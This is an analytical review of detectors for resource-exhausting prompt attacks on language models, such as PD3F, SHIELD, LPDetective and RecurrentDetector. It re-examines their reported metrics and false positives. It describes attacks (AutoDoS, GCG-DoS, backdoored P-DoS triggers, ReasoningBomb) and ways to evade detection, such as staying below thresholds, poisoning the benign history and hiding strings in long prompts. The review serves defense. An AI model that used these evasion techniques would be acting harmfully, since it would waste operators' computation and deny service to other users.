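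Zhang and colleagues describe the index as part of their defense on the input side. A 2026 survey with the same lead author repeats that description, but lists total inference time and output length among the features, which are known only after the model has responded. The description therefore makes sense only for the user's next request. A new account has no past requests to score, so an attacker who opens a fresh account for each prompt would avoid the penalty. If the attack came from planted text, the penalty would fall on an innocent user.

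A server could calculate a provisional consumption score while the model is still writing. Elapsed time, peak utilisation and the number of tokens so far can only increase, so the provisional score never exceeds the final one, and the server could act as soon as the score crossed the threshold. With the invented threshold of 2.6, it would act after about 680 tokens for both the long report and the attack. Li and colleagues, who developed ThinkTrap, suggest that future defenses use similar real-time signals, including accumulating resource use, the difficulty of decoding and the model's internal state.

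A service can also use completed requests to recognise similar prompts later, as *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes. When a prompt gets past the system's filters and triggers excessive output, the system tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible. It adds that part to a store of known attacks and checks later prompts against the store before they reach the main model. The first attack of its kind still uses the full amount of computation, but unlike a reputation score, which applies to only one account, the store applies to prompts from every account.

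### Grouping requests by their text

Past requests can be sorted by wording instead of resource use. Luo, Shen and Wu (2025), in *LPDetective*, did this to find bots, which are automated programs, that send a chatbot large numbers of messages built from the same template. Their method mines the chat logs in four steps:

1. Group the messages by user fingerprint, a compact code based on identifying features of the sender.
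2. Within each group, measure the edit distance between every pair of messages. This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one message into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
3. Merge the most similar messages into clusters, and then merge the most similar clusters, until the remaining ones are too far apart. The distance between two clusters is that of their least similar pair of messages, so every message in a cluster has to resemble all the others. Luo and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, or about one changed character in twenty.
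4. Compare the messages in each cluster and extract a search pattern, with fixed text where they agree and gaps where they differ.

A clustering algorithm forms the groups from the data. Before running the model, the service can also compare each new message with the resulting patterns and refuse any that match. Checking 1,000 messages took about 0.3 seconds.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024, of which 28.2 percent came from bots. Precision was 94.6 percent and recall was 93.4 percent, so about 2 percent of human messages matched a bot pattern. The labels came from Bing's existing bot-detection rules, which use evidence such as mouse movements and the reputation of the sender's network address. The scores measure agreement with those rules, including any mistakes in them. On two smaller sets of ChatGPT conversations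 that engineers labelled by hand, F1 was 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.94 for Bing Copilot.

The labels distinguish bots from humans, but they don't indicate whether a request takes a lot of computation. The second most common template in the Bing data, with 448 matching messages, told the chatbot to reply with only a number. Each reply would have needed only a few output tokens, so the Resource Index would probably have treated these messages as ordinary. Thousands of them could still burden a service through their combined load. Some bots may also belong to people who want the answers. One template asked for help planning advertising campaigns for a series of products on Amazon, and a seller could have been using it to save time.

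A single resource-exhausting prompt leaves no cluster of similar messages in the logs, however much computation it uses. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be slow to identify patterns it has not seen before. An attacker who rewrites a fluent prompt each time could avoid being clustered indefinitely, since even a light paraphrase usually changes far more than one character in twenty.

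## How well the Resource Index detects attacks

Zhang and colleagues report that the Resource Index recognises almost every attack and hardly ever flags a benign request. Their results support this for services that mostly give short answers. However, they did not test benign requests that produce long answers, which the index is most likely to mistake for attacks.

### The tests

The team ran six openly available models on its own servers: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. (The description of the experiment lists a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but the results are for one with 14 billion.) None of the six is a reasoning model, and the output limit was 4,096 tokens.

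The attacks were AutoDoS, which uses fluent requests, GCG-DoS, which uses unreadable strings, and P-DoS, which uses a trigger phrase that the attacker has planted during fine-tuning. The benign requests came from five standard sets of test questions:

- GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems.
- HellaSwag asks the model to choose the most plausible ending for a short passage.
- MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects.
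- HumanEval contains 164 programming problems.
- GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The table gives the average results over the six models.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GCG-DoS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P-DoS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The high recall is good evidence for the method because the three kinds of prompt look nothing alike. The index doesn't depend on what the prompt looks like, and an operator can set its thresholds without having seen any attacks.

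Zhang and colleagues also claim an "identification accuracy" of more than 99 percent. Accuracy usually means the share of all requests that a detector classifies correctly, but they use the word for precision, which doesn't count missed attacks.

Zhang and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2025 and published the paper that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Both versions have the same detection results. The published version adds a link to the code, so other researchers could rerun the tests, but no one seems to have independently replicated the results yet.

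### False positives on Mistral-7B

The Resource Index produced false positives in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. For Mistral-7B, their appendix lists a false positive rate of 5.35 percent in the AutoDoS test, 4.88 percent in the GCG-DoS test and 6.57 percent in the P-DoS test. For the smaller Llama model, it lists 0.93 percent in the P-DoS test. These figures contradict their conclusion, where they write that the index identifies attacks "without false positives for benign requests".

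The 5.35 percent FPR means that about one in 19 flagged requests was benign. Zhang and colleagues use FPR to stand for "False Prediction Rate", which they calculate as FP / (FP + TP). This is the formula for the false discovery rate. They describe it as the risk of wrongly intercepting normal requests, but that description fits the false-positive rate, which is what FPR normally stands for. The 5.35 percent does not measure the chance that the detector will flag an honest request.

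We can't calculate the actual false-positive rate without knowing the proportion of attacks in the test. The detector caught every attack on Mistral-7B, so if there were 1,000 attacks, it had 1,000 true positives. For 5.35 percent of its flags to be wrong, it must also have flagged about 57 benign requests. If the test contained 1,000 benign requests, the false-positive rate was 5.7 percent. If it contained 10,000, the rate was 0.57 percent.

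In general, if q is the false discovery rate:

False-positive rate = q ÷ (1 − q) × recall × (number of attacks ÷ number of benign requests)

The table applies this formula to all three figures for Mistral-7B, with a recall of 1.

| Test | False discovery rate, printed as "FPR" | True rate with two attacks per benign request | True rate with equal numbers | True rate with ten benign requests per attack |
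|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 5.35% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 0.57% |
| GCG-DoS | 4.88% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 0.51% |
| P-DoS | 6.57% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 0.70% |

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many attacks and benign requests they used to test detection, so we can't tell from the paper which column is right. The test was probably not tiny, because the smallest whole numbers that give 5.35 percent are 10 false positives among 187 flagged requests. That would mean at least 177 attacks, unless the figure is an average over several runs.

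The difference between the AutoDoS and GCG-DoS figures also shows why the false discovery rate is a poor substitute for the false-positive rate. Neither attack changes the model, so the detector should flag the same benign questions in both tests. If it did, the false-positive rate was the same in both, and the false discovery rate was lower for GCG-DoS only because that test contained about 10% more attacks.

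The appendix lists a false discovery rate of zero for the other four models in all three tests. Their false-positive rates must also be zero, since both rates have the number of false positives as their numerator. If the appendix is correct, the claim of no false positives holds for those four models on these questions.

### Figures that do not agree

Some of the reported results are inconsistent. For AutoDoS on the larger Llama model, Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 0.90, a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.91, but that recall and precision imply an F1 of 2 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 1.90, or 0.95. For the smallest Qwen model, they report an F1 of 0.95, although recall and precision are both 1.00, which implies an F1 of 1.00. Averaging over several runs could explain the first discrepancy but not the second.

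The main results and the appendix also conflict on which models had undetected AutoDoS attacks. In the main results, recall is below 1.00 for the larger Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in the appendix, the share of unflagged requests that were attacks, FN / (FN + TN), is zero for both. That share is 2.96 percent for the smaller Llama model, 1.01 percent for the smallest Qwen model and 9.09 percent for the largest, although all three have a recall of 1.00 in the main results, which means no attacks were missed.

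Zhang and colleagues may have put some results in the wrong columns. Suppose a test had 100 attacks and 100 benign requests, and the detector missed ten attacks and flagged no benign requests. Recall would be 0.90, F1 would be 0.95, and attacks would make up 10 of the 110 unflagged requests, or 9.09 percent. All three numbers appear in the AutoDoS results, but each is listed for a different model. If this explanation is right, the tests used equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, and the false-positive rate for Mistral-7B was between 5 and 7 percent. This is only a guess, but the raw counts would confirm or refute it.

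The precision figures for Mistral-7B are the same in both places apart from rounding, so these discrepancies don't affect the evidence of false positives on that model. They also cast little doubt on the detector's ability to catch the three attacks, since the lowest recall in the paper is 0.90.

### No long benign answers

Most of the benign test questions need only short answers. Three of the five sets are multiple choice, a GSM8K problem needs a few lines of arithmetic, and a HumanEval problem needs a single function. Zhang and colleagues' two examples of ordinary requests have answers of about 200 tokens. An attack that reaches the 4,096-token limit produces about twenty times as many tokens.

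The gap is so large that a fixed limit of 1,000 tokens might have separated the attacks from the benign requests just as well. Zhang and colleagues compare PD3F with eight other defenses, two of which are designed to control output length, but none flags every output above a certain length. The results therefore don't show whether the index is better than that simpler rule.

Regions D and F of the plot, where legitimate long requests might fall, were empty in the tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore have not measured how often the index would flag someone who wants a full report, a long translation or a software module. The invented long report in the previous section fell among the attacks.

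A small share of benign requests for long answers can raise a service's overall false-positive rate considerably. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of benign requests for short answers and 90 percent of those for long ones. If 5 percent of benign requests are for long answers, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 90, or about 5.5 percent, whereas a test containing only requests for short answers would give 1 percent.

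Li and colleagues tested a defense against ThinkTrap that scheduled requests according to their resource use. It kept the attack from monopolising the server, but it also delayed benign requests that needed long, uninterrupted outputs.

The PD3F results are still useful for a service whose traffic resembles the test questions. A homework helper or a customer-service chatbot may rarely need more than a few hundred tokens, and the index would probably catch these three attacks there with few false alarms. The results offer little guidance for a coding assistant or a tool for drafting reports. They also may not apply to reasoning models, where even a benign answer can involve thousands of tokens of reasoning.

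### When ordinary traffic changes

The thresholds come from the scores of past benign requests, so the false-positive rate depends on how those scores are spread. With the usual multiplier of λ = 1.5, about 0.35 percent of benign consumption scores lie above the upper threshold if the scores follow a bell curve. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which short answers are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer, the share is 4.8 percent. This share equals ¼ × 3^(−λ), so raising λ to 3 reduces it to 0.9 percent. Such a long tail could account for the false positives on Mistral-7B, though Zhang and colleagues do not explain them.

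The paper also doesn't report whether the benign requests used to set the thresholds were separate from those used to test them. If the two groups overlapped, the thresholds may fit the test requests better than they would fit new ones.

A longer history would not necessarily help people who make unusual requests. Suppose a tenth of a service's benign requests are for 3,000-token reports, and the rest have answers whose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 250 tokens. The upper quartile still falls among the shorter answers, because the reports make up less than a quarter of requests. With λ = 1.5, the threshold is about 1,000 tokens, and every report exceeds it. The reports also raise the benign average in the denominator of the consumption index, but if the operator calculates the thresholds with the same average, scores and thresholds fall by the same factor and the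 reports still exceed the threshold.

Traffic also changes over time. In the previous section's example, the average benign answer had 250 tokens and the consumption threshold was 2.6. Suppose the operator switches to a model that writes three times as much, so the average answer has 750 tokens and takes 21 seconds. A detector that still uses the old average gives this ordinary answer a score of 2.8 and flags it. A change of model could therefore suddenly turn a large share of benign requests into false positives.

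If answers become shorter, the detector instead starts to miss attacks. The old threshold allowed outputs of about 680 tokens. If the new average is 80 tokens, an attacker can make the model generate more than eight times as much as an ordinary user does without crossing the threshold.

Updating the history solves both problems, but only after the service has collected enough requests that it knows are benign. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often an operator should update it. Benign throughput stayed fairly stable when they varied the number of users and the number of requests per user, but they didn't report a test in which benign requests became longer or shorter.

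### Attacks that stay below the threshold

All three attacks tested are older than PD3F, so their designers weren't trying to avoid the index. Zhang and colleagues don't test an attacker who knows about the threshold and settles for outputs just short enough to stay under it.

The index would still limit how much output such an attacker could generate with each request. With a threshold of about 680 tokens, the attacker would need six requests to match one 4,096-token attack. That makes the attack more like a flood of requests, which ordinary rate limits can help stop. This protection weakens if the operator raises the threshold to let long reports through.

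An attacker could also raise the threshold if the operator adds every unflagged request to the benign history. Quartiles partly protect against this. If outputs just below the threshold made up a tenth of the history, and benign lengths followed the exponential distribution, the threshold would rise by about a third. Repeating the process would raise it further only if the attacker's share of the history also grew, because the quartiles depend on how many scores lie above them, not on how large those scores are.

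Some attacks might stay below the threshold even if the attacker doesn't try to hide them. In the rerun by Miao and colleagues, OverThink raised QwQ-32b's average output on GSM8K from 991 to 2,314 tokens. Relative to the benign average for the same questions, that is a consumption score of about 2.3. The example threshold is 2.6, so the index would classify the attack's average output as normal. Raising the threshold to accommodate people with harder mathematics problems would make the attack even less likely to be detected.

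## Detectors that read the prompt before generation

The Resource Index can only score a request after the model has finished answering it. A detector that reads the prompt can stop an attack before the model generates any output, which would save nearly all the computation. But it has less evidence, because it must judge from the text alone whether the answer will be very long and whether the sender wants one that long.

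### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. As the model processes a prompt, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

If the model gave every token in a prompt a probability of one in ten, the prompt's perplexity would be 10. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so it scores low, while a string of unrelated word fragments scores high. A perplexity filter flags every prompt that scores above a threshold.

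Zhang and colleagues measured average perplexity when they compared PD3F with other defenses:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| GCG-DoS | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| P-DoS | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

A threshold of 100 would separate the averages for GCG-DoS and P-DoS from the average for benign prompts. The P-DoS prompts probably contained an odd-looking trigger, and a trigger made of natural words might not stand out in this way.

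AutoDoS would pass the filter easily, since its prompts are more predictable than ordinary text. On the Llama model, they had a perplexity of 3.4, which means their tokens had a typical probability of 29 percent, compared with 7 percent for benign prompts. AutoDoS prompts are long, averaging 5,215 tokens in the tests reported in *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a study of a newer attack. They also repeat the same kind of sub-question, which probably makes each token easier to predict.

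An operator could also flag unusually low perplexity, but this might catch contracts, code and forms, which are highly predictable too. Zhang and colleagues give only averages, so we can't tell how many benign prompts score as low as AutoDoS prompts.

A short meaningless string can also escape the filter if it is in a long ordinary prompt. If 1,000 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 14.6 and the attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,104, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises only to 16.4. The usual remedy is to score the prompt in short windows and use the highest score, but a product code or a phrase in another language can then cause a false positive.

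### A change in entropy along the prompt

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) use entropy to look for the point where a prompt changes character. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before processing it. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is the sum of −p(v) × ln p(v) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain what comes next and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

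Their detector works in four steps:

1. Measure the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every user's message. Take the median and a measure of the spread.
2. For each token in the user's message, subtract that median from the entropy and divide by the spread. Call the result Z.
3. Keep a running total W. At each token, add Z to W, and reset W to zero if it becomes negative.
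4. Flag the prompt if W reaches a threshold.

If Z takes the values 0.8, −1.1, 0.4 and −0.6, W goes to 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0. If Z is 1.2 at every token, W passes a threshold of 10 at the ninth token. Isolated surprises therefore cancel out, while a lasting rise in uncertainty accumulates. The method adds little computation because the model already produces the probabilities it uses, although some commercial interfaces don't reveal them.

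Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the entropy detector on jailbreak prompts, not resource-exhausting ones. The test set had 1,012 harmful requests with machine-optimized endings and 1,012 benign prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt did no better than chance. The entropy detector had an F1 between 0.77 and 0.85 on six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filter. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. The running total therefore seems to matter more than the choice of entropy.

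The entropy detector's false discovery rate on LLaMA-2-7B was about 20 percent. Given the F1 score and the equal numbers of attack and benign prompts, this implies a false-positive rate of roughly 22 percent. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because the test used deliberately difficult benign prompts.

Among resource-exhausting prompts, the method seems best suited to attacks like RL-GOAL, which can add machine-chosen tokens to a normal request. AutoDoS prompts keep the same style throughout and have low perplexity, so the running total would probably never build up. Chatter Attack places its tokens before the question, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a prompt to future work.

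### Self-checks

An operator can also ask a language model to judge whether a request is an attack, showing it either the prompt (an input self-check) or the response (an output self-check). Phute and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 to catch harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues tested both forms against resource-exhausting prompts. The table shows the share of attacks each form caught on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order.

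| Attack | Input self-check | Output self-check |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20%, 0%, 50% |
| GCG-DoS | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| P-DoS | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The results fit the traces these attacks leave. AutoDoS is easier to recognise in the prompt, P-DoS shows only in the response, and GCG-DoS looks strange in both.

Running both checks would have caught nearly all the attack prompts in the paper. But the output check can save computation only if it runs while the model is still generating, and a benign request becomes a false positive if either check flags it. The paper lists scores of 98 to 100 percent for a "baseline", which probably means the share of benign requests that passed. All the attack scores are multiples of ten, so Zhang and colleagues may have tried only a few prompts for each attack.

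### Estimating the length of the answer

A more direct approach is to predict how long the answer will be. *The Cost of Being Wordy* (2025), from the security company Protect AI, describes the company's classifier, which sorts prompts into five categories by expected output length. For prose, the shortest category is under 150 words and the longest is over 3,000. The best versions used small language-understanding models and had an F1 of about 0.85 per category. The classifier also estimates a word count, which was fairly accurate up to 500 words but increasingly scattered after that.

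The word, character and line counts used for training ranged up to 10¹⁵, far more than any model could write in one response. For some prompts, the classifier must therefore have learned to predict the length requested rather than the length a model would produce. This is enough to detect a prompt with an explicit request for a million words. It would probably fail on the AutoDoS prompts that understate how long the response will be, and on GCG-DoS strings, which contain no length request.

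Even a perfect length predictor would have false positives. One of Protect AI's examples of a hostile prompt asks for a 400-page historical novel, which a legitimate user might well want.

Scheduling researchers have measured the prediction error more carefully, because predicting which answers will be short helps a server arrange its work better. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, trained a small network to predict answer length from the served model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They ran each prompt 16 times and compared the prediction with the median answer length. The table gives each pair of figures in tokens, first for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Llama-3-8B.

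| Task | Average error of the best predictor | Average error when always guessing the same length | Average distance of repeated runs from their median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30, 20 | 60, 32 | 33, 20 |
| Coding | 32, 27 | 56, 38 | 25, 27 |
| Long sequences | 51, 38 | 146, 96 | 57, 56 |
| Chat | 114, 93 | 265, 213 | 56, 46 |

An average error of 114 tokens would hardly matter for a detector looking for outputs of 4,096 tokens. But Wang and colleagues did not test attack prompts, and a small average error doesn't rule out the rare large errors that matter most for detection.

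The last column shows a limit that better training can't remove. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give answers of very different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each run 100 times. On average, a prompt's 90th-percentile answer length was 4.62 times its median, and its 99th-percentile length was 10.77 times its median. At those ratios, a benign prompt with a median answer of 300 tokens would exceed 1,386 tokens in one run in ten and 3,231 tokens in one run in a hundred.

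The same paper therefore predicts a range of possible answer lengths for each prompt and assigns each length a probability. A detector could use these probabilities to estimate the chance that an answer will exceed a limit. Its operator would still have to choose the chance at which to flag a prompt, and a low threshold would flag many people whose answers turn out to be short.

For reasoning models, a detector also has to predict the length of the hidden reasoning. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text reason longer on harder questions, so the prompt gives some indication of that length. There is weaker evidence that a model's internal state can be used to predict it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that this state generally contains little information about later reasoning. On one task where the length of the reasoning was predictable, it simply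 depended on the length of the input.

The *ReasoningBomb* tests included a predictor of which of two prompts would lead to more reasoning. It was right for 71 percent of pairs, against 50 percent by chance, excluding outputs that reached the length limit. Across ten models, the attack's short, fluent puzzles led to an average of 17,096 to 18,759 output tokens, depending on the version of the attack. Genuine problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, averaged 11,926. A predictor with this error rate would be unreliable at telling such puzzles from difficult homework.

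### SHIELD

SHIELD, which Sivaroopan and colleagues published in January 2026, combines several kinds of evidence. It checks each prompt in up to three stages and rejects it as soon as one stage flags it:

- **Similarity search (97 milliseconds).** An embedding model converts the prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. SHIELD compares this with the vectors of known attack prompts and flags the new prompt if the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.6.
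- **Substring match (63 milliseconds).** SHIELD searches the prompt for known attack fragments. This catches a short fragment in a long ordinary text, where the similarity search may miss it.
- **Model judgement (1,600 milliseconds).** A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, classifies the prompt. It receives written instructions and the most similar known attacks as examples.

Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that SHIELD saves time when it catches an attack before the model judgement. A benign request still has to pass all three stages, which takes about 1.8 seconds if they run one after another. As SHIELD learns more attacks, it can reject attackers faster, but benign requests take just as long.

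A fast detector can reduce that wait by selecting which prompts a model needs to judge. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with their entropy detector and a guard model, which is a language model that screens requests for another one. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, about 96 percent of them benign, the entropy detector cut calls to the guard by up to 42 percent with little effect on F1. But AutoDoS prompts would probably have low entropy scores and skip the guard.

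#### Grouping attacks by how they work

SHIELD keeps a cache of attack types, each with a plain-language description of how it works. The cache is separate from the store of prompts and fragments that the first two stages use. When an attack gets through, an updating program compares it with the descriptions, then adds the responsible fragment to the store. If no description fits, the program also writes a new one, and another program rewrites the instructions for the model judgement.

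In one illustration, Sivaroopan and colleagues start SHIELD with descriptions of only two non-semantic attacks. An AutoDoS prompt passes all three stages. The updating program then traces the long output to a chain of subtasks and adds a description of this type of attack. The model judgement later catches another AutoDoS prompt with different wording. LPDetective could not have grouped the two prompts, because it requires nearly identical text.

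The table gives F1 scores as percentages, with LLaMA2 as the protected model. The harm filter is an input self-check like the one Phute and colleagues proposed.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD outperforms the perplexity filter mainly on AutoDoS. The filter did nearly as well on GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL and slightly better on EOGen, although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently has the highest scores. An operator who only worries about non-semantic attacks might prefer the filter, which needs no second model. Neither result covers P-DoS, because SHIELD is designed for a model that nobody has tampered with.

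Sivaroopan and colleagues report no false-positive rates for the whole system, and these can't be calculated from F1 alone. With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, an F1 of 95.3 percent could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 10 percent. A score of 100 percent does mean that test had no false positives, but its benign prompts came from the same short-answer datasets that Zhang and colleagues used.

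#### False positives in the similarity search

Sivaroopan and colleagues chose the similarity threshold of 0.6 so that this stage would flag no benign requests in a validation set of 100 prompts. They set it using one attack, EOGen, on one model. Because they chose the threshold to avoid false positives on this set, the lack of them is weak evidence about new prompts. If 50 of the 100 prompts were benign and the threshold was just above their highest score, one in 51 new benign prompts would exceed it on average. A threshold further above that score would flag fewer.

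With a fixed threshold, SHIELD may also flag a larger share of benign prompts as it stores more attacks. The search uses the highest similarity between a prompt and any stored attack, and a new attack can raise that number but never lower it. The risk is greatest when the stored attacks are fluent, because an AutoDoS prompt may resemble a real request on the same subject.

Sivaroopan and colleagues discuss the risk of false positives if an operator lowers the threshold, and they recommend human supervision for any automatic adjustment. However, they don't address what happens when the updating program examines a long benign answer. In their example, the program confirms an attack when the suspicious text, run on its own, produces 4,096 tokens of output. A legitimate request for a long report could produce the same result. If the program added that request to the store, SHIELD might reject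 similar requests from every other user.

### A legitimate request that fits SHIELD's learned rule

After SHIELD was trained on AutoDoS, its instructions for the model judgement contained a rule that classifies a prompt as malicious if it asks for many responses, such as seven, and emphasises detailed explanations or examples.

If a chemistry teacher asks for ten practice questions, each with a detailed worked solution, the rule flags the request because it meets both conditions. At 150 words per question and solution, the answer would be about 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens, which is about half the 4,096-token limit in many of the attack tests. The teacher would use the whole answer. A request for six long essays could produce far more output but would fall below the rule's example of seven.

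The rule for all attack types together is less specific but has the same problem. It covers prompts likely to cause excessive output and still includes requests for many outputs with detailed explanations as an example.

The judging model also receives known attacks as examples for comparison, which might keep it from wrongly flagging the teacher's request. In one case reported by Sivaroopan and colleagues, the harm filter wrongly flagged a real combinatorics problem because it asked for a detailed solution, but SHIELD classified the problem correctly when it had the examples. That problem was a single question, though, and did not resemble an AutoDoS attack. The teacher's request has the same form as the stored attacks, so the examples could make a false positive more likely.

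The reported F1 of 100 percent doesn't measure false positives on harmless requests for long lists of detailed items, because the benign datasets contain no such requests. A fair test would include requests for lesson plans, product descriptions and lists of interview questions.

The program that writes these rules doesn't correct for this either. It generates candidate instructions, scores each by its F1 on a validation set, and uses the better ones to produce the next candidates. On EOGen, this raised F1 by about 30 percentage points. But if the validation set contains no benign requests for many detailed items, an instruction's F1 won't fall when it flags every request of that kind.

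### Attacks on the guard model

Guard models are vulnerable too. Zhou and colleagues showed in June 2026 that planted text can make them reason for much longer than usual before they reach a verdict. SHIELD defends against this by running the judging model separately with a tight token budget, which is feasible because the verdict can be a single word. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest flagging any prompt that uses up the budget and holding it for inspection. This limits the computation an attacker can waste, but a benign prompt that takes too long to judge becomes another false positive.

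## Detectors that watch the output as it is generated

Once the model starts writing, a detector can check whether the output is still making progress and stop generation if it isn't, rather than having to predict the answer from the prompt. But the model uses computation on every token the detector reads, so this saves much only if the detector recognises an attack well before the output limit.

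### What the output reveals

Repeated text is the easiest sign to check. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) classifies an output as a loop if it ends with the same 5 to 40 tokens, repeated exactly, at least three times. This rule misses loops that repeat a longer passage, and *Pangu Embedded* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, notes that endless loops repeated whole sentences and paragraphs more often than single characters. It also misses loops in which a name or number changes each time.

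*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a loop began, the entropy of the next token fell towards zero, and the model's internal state at a given word became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Reasoning models that got stuck repeating statements had first gone over the same ideas in different words. A detector that reads the internal state may therefore detect a loop earlier than one that reads only the words.

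A persistently low score for the end-of-sequence token is weaker evidence of an attack. Some attacks work by keeping this score low, but it is also low through most of an ordinary long answer because the model hasn't finished. *LoopLLM*, a paper on an attack that causes loops, also reports that prompts have less control over this token as the output grows.

In reasoning models, the answer may settle long before the reasoning ends. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) describes a test that interrupted a model after each line of reasoning and sampled 128 answers. The share of correct answers often levelled off early.

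### RecurrentDetector

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, developed RecurrentDetector, a small neural network that looks for loops in a language model's activations. It works in five steps:

1. For each token, record which neurons are active in the feed-forward part of every layer. Each neuron counts as on or off, so the result is a long string of ones and zeros.
2. Compare every pair of tokens. Their similarity is the share of neurons in the same state, so two tokens that agree on 95 of 100 neurons score 0.95.
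3. Keep each token's highest similarity to any other token. On average, this number rose above 0.95 in loops and stayed around 0.85 in other outputs.
4. Once the output has 400 tokens, give these numbers to the small network after every new token, both in their original order and sorted by size.
5. Stop generation if the network classifies the output as a loop.

The network learns the difference between loops and other outputs from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for how much repetition is too much. (Anyone rebuilding it will have to guess one detail. The network takes 120 inputs, which is enough for 60 tokens if each number appears twice, but the paper doesn't explain which 60.)

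Yu and colleagues used 3,400 prompts, 80 percent for training and the rest for testing. They took 1,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each of six models, they added 200 attack prompts, which were short meaningless strings that made the model write until it reached a 2,000-token limit. They also added 200 similar strings per model that had failed to do so.

The paper gives rates but no counts, so the last two columns of the table show the smallest whole numbers that reproduce the reported recall, false-positive rate, accuracy and F1.

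| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 70 of 71 | 2 of 125 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 12 of 20 | 2 of 75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.0% | 0% | 4 of 8 | 0 of 75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 229 of 250 | 13 of 250 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 2.3% | 26 of 26 | 1 of 44 |
| Vicuna-13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 33 of 34 | 2 of 53 |
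| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% | | |

The counts are consistent only if "false-positive rate" has its usual meaning here, unlike "FPR" in the PD3F paper. Judging by the counts, some of the tests also seem to have been small. Yu and colleagues think newer models may give better results because their activation patterns are more consistent, but the worst result may come from only eight attacks.

The average false-positive rate of 2.6 percent probably understates the risk for people who want long answers. Yu and colleagues chose to start checking at 400 tokens because 78 percent of ShareGPT responses are shorter than that, so RecurrentDetector can't flag those responses. If the benign test outputs had similar lengths, all the false positives came from the longest 22 percent, and the detector flagged about 12 percent of those.

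Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues compare this with 14 to 25 milliseconds per token for GPT-4o, so checking after every token would add roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percent to generation time at that speed. They don't say whether the 0.36 milliseconds includes comparing the activations, which takes more work as the output grows. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it.

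All the attack prompts in the test were non-semantic. RecurrentDetector might also catch P-DoS, which often causes repetition, but an AutoDoS output moves from one subtask to the next and may never look like a loop.

### Stopping redundant reasoning

Most methods that shorten reasoning aim to save computation on ordinary questions, as Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 survey of the field. One example is PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which looks for reasoning steps that only return to conclusions the model has already reached. When it finds one, it checks the answer before stopping the reasoning, because a model can reach an answer before it has finished correcting itself.

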